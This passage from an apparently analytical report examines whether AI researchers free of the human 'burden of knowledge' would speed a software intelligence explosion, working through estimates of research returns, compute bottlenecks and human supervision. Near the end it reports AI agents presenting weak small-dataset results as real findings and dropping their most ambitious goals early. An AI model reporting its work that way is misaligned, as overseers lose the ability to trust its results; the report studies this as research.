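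The experiments with 100 agents put every agent on the same problem, so they probably make λ look worse than it would be in a real company. A company could spread its agents across thousands of projects and keep a complete record of who is doing what, which human science has never had. But a million copies would need a million useful things to do, and the first copies would take the best projects.

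Good records inside one company also wouldn't prevent different companies from duplicating each other's work. If competing developers train their models on much of the same text, their AI researchers could make many of the same discoveries.

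## How would an escape from the burden change forecasts of a software-driven takeoff?

An escape from the burden of knowledge would make a software intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, because forecasters estimate how quickly research gets harder using the past work of human researchers, who carried that burden. The correction is probably small compared with the other uncertainties in these forecasts. But several central estimates of r, the returns to software research, are so close to the threshold of 1 that even a small correction could matter.

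### Why the threshold is 1

In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers that reduce the computing power each researcher needs. Suppose a company's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers halve the computing power needed. After two months, the same computers can run two. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers each further halving takes.

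| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for each doubling | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Twice as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Research gets harder in all three cases, but in the last one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into eight months.

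The idea production function leads to the same threshold. If computing power is fixed, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, so A can replace R in the equation. Ord shows that the growth of A per unit of time is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Since r is λ/β, this means r must exceed 1.

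Progress could still be fast below the threshold. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

### How forecasters estimate r

No one can yet observe how quickly fully automated research runs into diminishing returns, so forecasters use the history of human research. If software has improved at a steady rate, then

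r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

This follows from the idea production function, in which A grows at the rate δ · R^λ · A^(−β). That rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A.

Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate covers computer algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Epoch AI's more careful analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, gives 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

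These figures describe people who had more computing power every year and mostly measure efficiency alone. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would be different, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the image recognition figure and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
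| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces smarter models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are partly guesswork, and the largest ones roughly cancel. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

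Their forecast begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8. Progress then accelerates or slows depending on r. They also assume that software can advance by 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates before it reaches a limit, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way.

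After running the model many times with different inputs, they give about a 60% chance that the explosion squeezes more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it squeezes in more than ten. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. With the median r of 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the way to the limit, so a small change in r greatly changes how long the acceleration lasts.

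### Efficiency and capability

Models like this treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this can't be right for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

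Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People do the remaining tasks. The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one can't fully make up for too little work on another.

A software-driven takeoff requires AI both to do more research tasks and to become more efficient at them. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 900 AI researchers. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company can never do more research than 1,000 researchers could, because it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. If AI gets more efficient but can still do only half the tasks, the tasks left to people limit total research. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks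 substitute for each other, even with unlimited AI labour the company would then do only about six times as much research as the 100 people could alone.

An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. One of them, the efficiency returns, is r calculated for the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli estimates that this kind of efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

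To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, and attributes just under half of the horizon's growth to software. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

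The capability estimate is less certain than it seems. It depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks, which Tadepalli infers from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much of AI research.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
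| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed 1, which produces an explosion. In another 37%, only capability improves fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only show what follows from the spread of published estimates.

In 80% of the simulations, AI efficiency limits progress more tightly than the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks. In the main estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises that ceiling about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing down. An escape from the burden of knowledge would help both, but it would matter more for efficiency because efficiency gains are so close to the minimum needed.

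### How much of β is the burden?

All of these estimates measure research effort by the number of people, their papers or their pay. If those people became less productive because they had more to learn and their expertise narrowed, β already includes that loss.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments all interact with existing technology in the same way. This lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI researchers will do. The assumption fails if existing knowledge burdens people but not AI systems.

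The correction can be calculated from Jones's model, in which β is 1 − a + m(d − 1/c) and the last term is the burden of knowledge. With the illustrative values used earlier, β is 1.05 and the burden accounts for 0.25 of that, or about 24%. If AI researchers escaped the burden entirely and nothing else changed, β would fall to 0.80 and r would rise by a factor of 1.05/0.80, or about 1.31. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 for efficiency returns would become about 1.40.

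That illustrates the method and is not an estimate for AI research. Changing m from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the burden's share of β to about 6%, and r would rise only to 1.14. It would also be a mistake to subtract 0.25 from other people's values of β, because the size of β depends on the units used for technology, although the burden's share of it doesn't. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, for example, imply a β of 0.25, which the subtraction would reduce to zero.

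The next table applies three possible shares to both forecasts. The corrections are original calculations, and the simulation results are approximated from Tadepalli's published ranges. The last column assumes, as Davidson and Houlden do, that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

| Burden's share of β | Tadepalli's efficiency returns | Simulations with an explosion | Davidson and Houlden's median r | Share of the way to the limit before progress slows |
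| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.07 | 49% | 1.20 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.19 | about 59% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 25% | 1.43 | about 75% | 1.60 | 38% |

Removing a burden that makes up 10% of β would make an explosion noticeably more likely. Removing one that makes up 25% would make progress accelerate more than twice as far, and more sharply. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, software has to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubles, and removing the 25% burden would cut this to about 9 doublings.

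The correction would matter much less if r were already well above 1. At an r of 2.5, removing the same burden would cut the number of doublings only from 5.6 to 4.8.

Escaping the burden would also make little difference if r were only one of several obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. The recent figure is about 9%, and it relies on productivity gains reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider exaggerated.

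If the burden makes up 25% of β, removing it would lower their threshold from 15% to about 12%, which is still above 9%. The burden would have to make up more than 40% to change their conclusion about recent progress. But they expect the 9% to keep rising, and a lower threshold would be easier to reach.

A burden that has stopped growing adds nothing to β, but escaping it could still make the first automated researchers more productive. Davidson and Houlden assume that each AI system is only as capable as the person it replaces. Suppose mastering the whole field made each system 3.2 times as productive, as in the earlier example of someone who had known a tenth of it. Research in their model also depends on experiments, so progress would start only about 1.8 times as fast. The whole explosion would then take a little over half as long, and r would not change.

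### What takeoff forecasters say about the burden

Forethought's two forecasts and Tadepalli's do not adjust β for the burden of knowledge. They mostly explain β by fishing out. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Ord calls β the fishing-out effect.

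This is the standard explanation in growth economics, and it may be mostly right for AI. But the forecasts rely on it without any argument that the burden is small. Eth and Davidson mention specialization, though only as one way people continue to achieve more.

Davidson and Houlden come closest to Jones's argument when they estimate how far software is from its limits. They suggest that the human brain gets far too little training for its size, partly because people don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. AI systems without this restriction might learn 10 to 100,000 times as efficiently. Davidson and Houlden also point out that an expert in AI spends at most eight hours a day on relevant learning. Limited lifetimes and slow learning are two of the main causes of the burden in Jones's account. Davidson and Houlden, though, use them to estimate how good software could eventually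 become, and the estimate of r still comes from people who had those limits.

Ekerdt and Wu found that the average ability of researchers fell as more people joined the profession. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that λ should therefore be closer to 1 for AI researchers, since extra copies wouldn't be less able than the first, though it leaves this correction out of its own estimates. The same reasoning would also justify a correction for the burden of knowledge, but forecasters would have to avoid counting the same loss of productivity twice.

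*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the rising difficulty of research may be only a minor friction once AI can do the work. Adding computing power is much quicker and cheaper than spending years training more people. This advantage lets R grow faster but doesn't change β. It also doesn't help much in a software intelligence explosion, where computing power stays fixed by definition.

### Reasons to expect a small correction

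AI is a young field, and its published research shows little sign of a fast-growing burden. The number of papers per author has fallen by only about 0.8% a year. According to figures that Tadepalli cites, research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by about 23% a year. If software progress stayed steady while that happened, output per researcher fell by about 19% a year, and the fall in papers per author would account for roughly 4% of the decline. (The share of β would be about 8% if λ were 0.5, because duplication would then explain half of the decline.)

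A 4% share would raise an r of 1.07 to only 1.11. But papers per author is a poor measure of what researchers achieve, and it doesn't account for private knowledge inside AI companies, where the burden could be heavier.

Forecasters could also mistake fishing out for the burden of knowledge. Improving a leading language model now takes experts in data, chips and testing, but this may be because people have already found most of the improvements that one expert could make alone. An AI system that knew all three subjects wouldn't need a team, but it would still have to do more work for each improvement than researchers did ten years ago. Removing all the extra effort from β would therefore make the forecast too optimistic.

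The correction also applies only to the work that AI does. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, though their share shrinks, and they would still have to learn what those tasks require. If people have to understand and approve AI systems' work, their burden might even grow faster, since the systems would produce new knowledge much faster than people can read it.

### Could AI researchers face a burden of their own?

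The forecasts assume that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But as knowledge accumulates, each AI researcher might have to read more documents, store more facts or consider more possibilities for every task. Some of the efficiency gains would then go towards coping with the extra knowledge.

If this extra work raises the compute needed to run each copy by 7% every time software efficiency doubles, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.87 per doubling instead of 2. Research effort then grows roughly in proportion to A^0.9, and the condition for an explosion becomes 0.9 × r > 1. An r of 1.07 is no longer enough, because 0.9 × 1.07 is 0.96. In this example, the extra compute cancels the benefit of removing a burden that made up 10% of β.

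If the cost rose faster than that, AI researchers would be worse off than the estimates from human research imply, even though each copy still learned far more cheaply than a person. Rising training costs could have a similar effect if models needed more and more examples before they could use new ideas.

More duplicated research would also offset the correction to β. Since r is λ/β, a 10% fall in λ cancels a 10% fall in β. Copies that think alike could easily lower λ by that much, so a forecast that corrects β for the burden but keeps the human value of λ would probably overstate the benefit.

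### Why existing data can't settle r

Uncertainty about the burden is small compared with the disagreement over how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli combines four estimates of that growth. One, based on the falling price of running AI models, is 1.17 a year on the continuous scale. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, is 0.09. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

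The measure of research effort matters just as much to r. Keeping Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 and changing only who or what counts as effort gives very different answers:

| Measure of research effort | Growth rate of effort | Efficiency returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff at leading companies, plus computing power for experiments | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Staff at leading companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
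| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

Counting only researchers at the leading companies leaves out people whose ideas those companies use. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, a technique researchers developed for image recognition. Counting everyone in the sector includes many people whose work never affected the leading models. No obvious compromise between the two would give a reliable answer.

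Better records of human research would narrow the range, but they would still only measure β for people. Experiments could measure β directly for AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress. Doing this with people would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

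Those experiments would measure λ and the need for computing power better than they would measure β. To measure β, a company could give one AI system equal budgets to improve an older training program and a newer one. Because the same system would work on both, human education couldn't affect the comparison. The main difficulty is that today's models already know how people improved the older program. The company would need a model trained only on text from before those improvements, which might be too weak to do the research.

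The importance of breadth would be easier to test. A company could give some AI agents the records of a single specialty and others the records of every specialty, with the same amount of compute for both groups, and compare how much each group improved a model. All the agents would still have whatever they learned in training, so the test would probably understate the value of breadth. But if access to every specialty's records made almost no difference, even on problems that cross specialties, then narrow expertise has probably done little to slow human researchers either, and forecasters could leave β roughly unchanged.

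## What would still slow AI research if the burden were gone?

Even if automated AI researchers escaped the burden of knowledge completely, experiments would still take computing power, some tasks would still be hard to automate, and the people in charge would still need time to understand the results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) writes that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may let it "overcome human creative limits". But he argues that limits on the parts of research other than having ideas could keep progress from accelerating much.

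### How much can AI gain by excelling at half the work?

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and writing up the result. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

The strength of these bottlenecks depends on a number, θ (theta), that describes how the tasks are averaged. If θ is 1, progress depends on the ordinary average, so doing well at one task makes up for doing badly at another. If θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the weakest tasks. Average speed works the same way, so someone who drives half the distance of a journey at 30 miles per hour can't average more than 60, however fast they drive the other half.

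Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI becomes vastly better at tasks that used to take five of them. The other five weeks remain, so the lab can work at most twice as fast unless it moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks. With twice the resources, those tasks might take only two and a half weeks, which would make the project four times as fast. The table shows both cases when θ is −1 and the lab originally spent half its budget on each set of tasks.

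| AI's productivity gain at half the tasks | Speed-up with other tasks unchanged | Speed-up with the budget reallocated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 4 times |

As Jones put it in the San Francisco Fed talk, "Bottlenecks kill infinities."

AI can raise the ceiling much further by taking over more tasks. If it became infinitely productive at 90% of them, the ceiling with a reallocated budget would be 100 times instead of 4. Jones also calculates that if machines already account for a third of research spending, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over about half of the tasks people do now to achieve a tenfold acceleration. If they took over 80%, they would need to become only about ten times as productive.

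Escaping the burden of knowledge would make AI more productive at tasks that need broad expertise, but the same ceilings would apply. In an earlier example, a researcher who had mastered the whole field produced 3.2 times as much as one who knew a tenth of it. If breadth helped that much with only half the tasks, research would be about 1.5 times as fast, or 1.6 times as fast if the budget were reallocated.

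These calculations depend heavily on θ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in 2019. It seemed to be negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they compared teams made up of different people, so the estimates may not carry over to machines. Jones also points to an earlier research tool, the computer, which takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced dramatically faster as a result.

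Software design may be an exception, because almost all of it is thinking. Jones suggests that superintelligent AI could speed up such fields enormously. AI research resembles software design in that nobody has to grow cells or build a telescope. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company has a limited number of them.

### Can better researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

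A software intelligence explosion would add AI researchers but no chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more of it per employee, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for the fixed supply of chips. If r also exceeds 1, advances can speed up further advances, as in the forecasts discussed earlier.

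When the elasticity is below 1, useful research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. (A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.) Progress then keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that the same effort produces ever larger percentage improvements. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. In the earlier example, removing the burden lowered β only from 1.05 to 0.80, so progress would slow down less quickly but wouldn't accelerate.

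Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two versions of their model. The version that counts raw computing power gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much compute per employee when its price halves relative to wages. The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

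The answers differ because companies' largest models grew so quickly. Each calculation got cheaper, but a near-full-size experiment got more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. They were switching to something that had become cheaper if research depends on raw computing power, but paying more for something staff couldn't replace if it depends on near-full-size experiments.

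Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong, because this assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The higher estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently.

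A common reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can pick more promising ideas or design tests that answer several questions at once. Escaping the burden should help, since a researcher who knows every earlier experiment, including the failures, can avoid repeating them. Suppose one in 20 of a company's experiments now leads to an improvement. If AI researchers with broader knowledge raised this to one in five, the company would get four times as many improvements from the same chips. But even if every experiment succeeded, the gain would be only 20-fold unless the improvements also got bigger.

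Better researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If they can predict how a method will work in a large model from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one at full size. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if the ratio of test size to model size stays fixed. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller tests, relative to the models they were trying to improve.

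### The burden could return through people

As long as people are in charge, they have to set the goals of AI research, check important results and decide whether a new system is safe to use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that monitoring AI systems becomes much more important if they can build their own successors. To do this work well, people have to learn what the systems have found, and people still learn at human speed.

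A company can't copy a human supervisor, so each one has to learn the latest results separately. If AI systems made a decade's worth of discoveries every year, supervisors would have ten times as much new material to keep up with. They would probably respond as human researchers have, by specializing and working in larger teams.

Suppose people spend one week of a ten-week project choosing its direction and checking the result. If AI does the other nine weeks' work almost instantly, research can become ten times as fast. But if people also need a week to read about earlier AI discoveries, the project takes two weeks and is only five times as fast. The speed-up would keep shrinking as discoveries accumulated, unless people found a way to learn less for each project.

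AI systems can help supervisors by summarizing results, answering questions and checking each other's work. But a supervisor who reads only a summary has to trust that it leaves out nothing important. A company could also speed up research by having people check less, at the risk of missing a serious mistake.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model what can go wrong when people depend on AI to condense knowledge for them. In their model, people combine the condensed knowledge into new ideas. More of it gives them more to combine, but too much overwhelms them, so they are most productive with an intermediate amount.

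For example, suppose researchers work best with 100 pages of condensed results. If they have 300 pages and faster AI progress cuts this to 200, they become more productive. If they have 80 pages and it cuts them to 60, they lose useful leads and become less productive. Mi and colleagues call this middle region, where people have somewhat less than the ideal amount, the "AI trap". When people have much less than the ideal amount, faster AI progress lets them use more knowledge, so it helps again. Their example of a lead that could be lost is the grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and later used to make highways safer. An AI system that condensed research for highway engineers might have left out the work on runways.

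In the model, the trap lowers what each researcher achieves, but faster AI progress still always raises long-run growth, with a larger share of the workforce doing research where necessary. Mi and colleagues don't estimate where real researchers are on the curve. They also assume that only people can have new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results in mathematics. The model therefore describes human supervisors better than it describes automated researchers.

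Testing and checking already hold up many scientists who use AI. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists for a study released in September 2026. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

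The growing backlogs fit Jones's task model, where speeding up one task leaves another as the bottleneck. They are weaker evidence about the burden of knowledge, because a scientist can fully understand a hypothesis and still lack the equipment to test it. The time spent checking is more directly related to the burden, but these figures don't show whether it is rising. The sample may also include too many frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels.

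Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas. In most AI research, software can run the tests, but people still have to decide whether a test measured the right thing.

### Did AI research speed up in 2026?

AI seems to have sped up some parts of AI research much more than the whole. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capabilities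 had risen at a steady rate.

This doesn't mean that the AI systems were struggling with the burden of knowledge. They might have known everything they needed but worked mostly on code that was never the bottleneck. Their help might also have been just enough to offset research getting harder.

In November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, put more emphasis on AI's contribution, telling the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in both better models and faster releases, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. The interview and the October report could both be right, because a company can release models more often without advancing the frontier faster, and because the interview also covers later models. The index is better evidence of the overall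 pace up to October than the number of releases.

Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between coding and overall progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company's code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026, far more than METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up in the progress of Anthropic's models. In Jones's model with θ at −1, an eightfold gain on half the tasks would speed up research by 1.8 to 2.2 times. The match with METR's estimate could easily be a coincidence, since extra computing power can also speed up progress and eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as useful.

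OpenAI's figures mostly measure labour. In July it announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model (cited in Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Savings like this don't show whether the model helped because it knew more than the researchers or because it worked faster.

In a more informative test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two machine learning papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credits for GPU experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

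The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

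The grading wasn't blind, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program and found nearly all the same problems, though newer models might do better.

The agents mostly lacked the judgement to recognize weak evidence and start again. Lack of knowledge seems to have been a smaller problem, because they understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, although they engaged only shallowly with earlier work. Human researchers may acquire that judgement during their long training, by watching experienced colleagues abandon bad ideas. If so, acquiring it is part of the burden of knowledge, which these agents hadn't fully escaped. Otherwise, poor judgement is a separate bottleneck that broader knowledge won't fix.

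Agents also have trouble when they choose the question themselves. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers that AI agents produced this way. Two other AI models gave them average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. AI reviewers may be poor judges of novelty, but the scores suggest that an agent can do sound work on a question that isn't very interesting.

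Both reviewers scored the papers even lower for clarity, at 2.3 and 2.0. The human authors in the test by Kirgis and colleagues also found the agents' writing dense and had trouble telling what mattered. Unclear writing makes each AI result harder for people to learn, which adds to the supervisors' burden.
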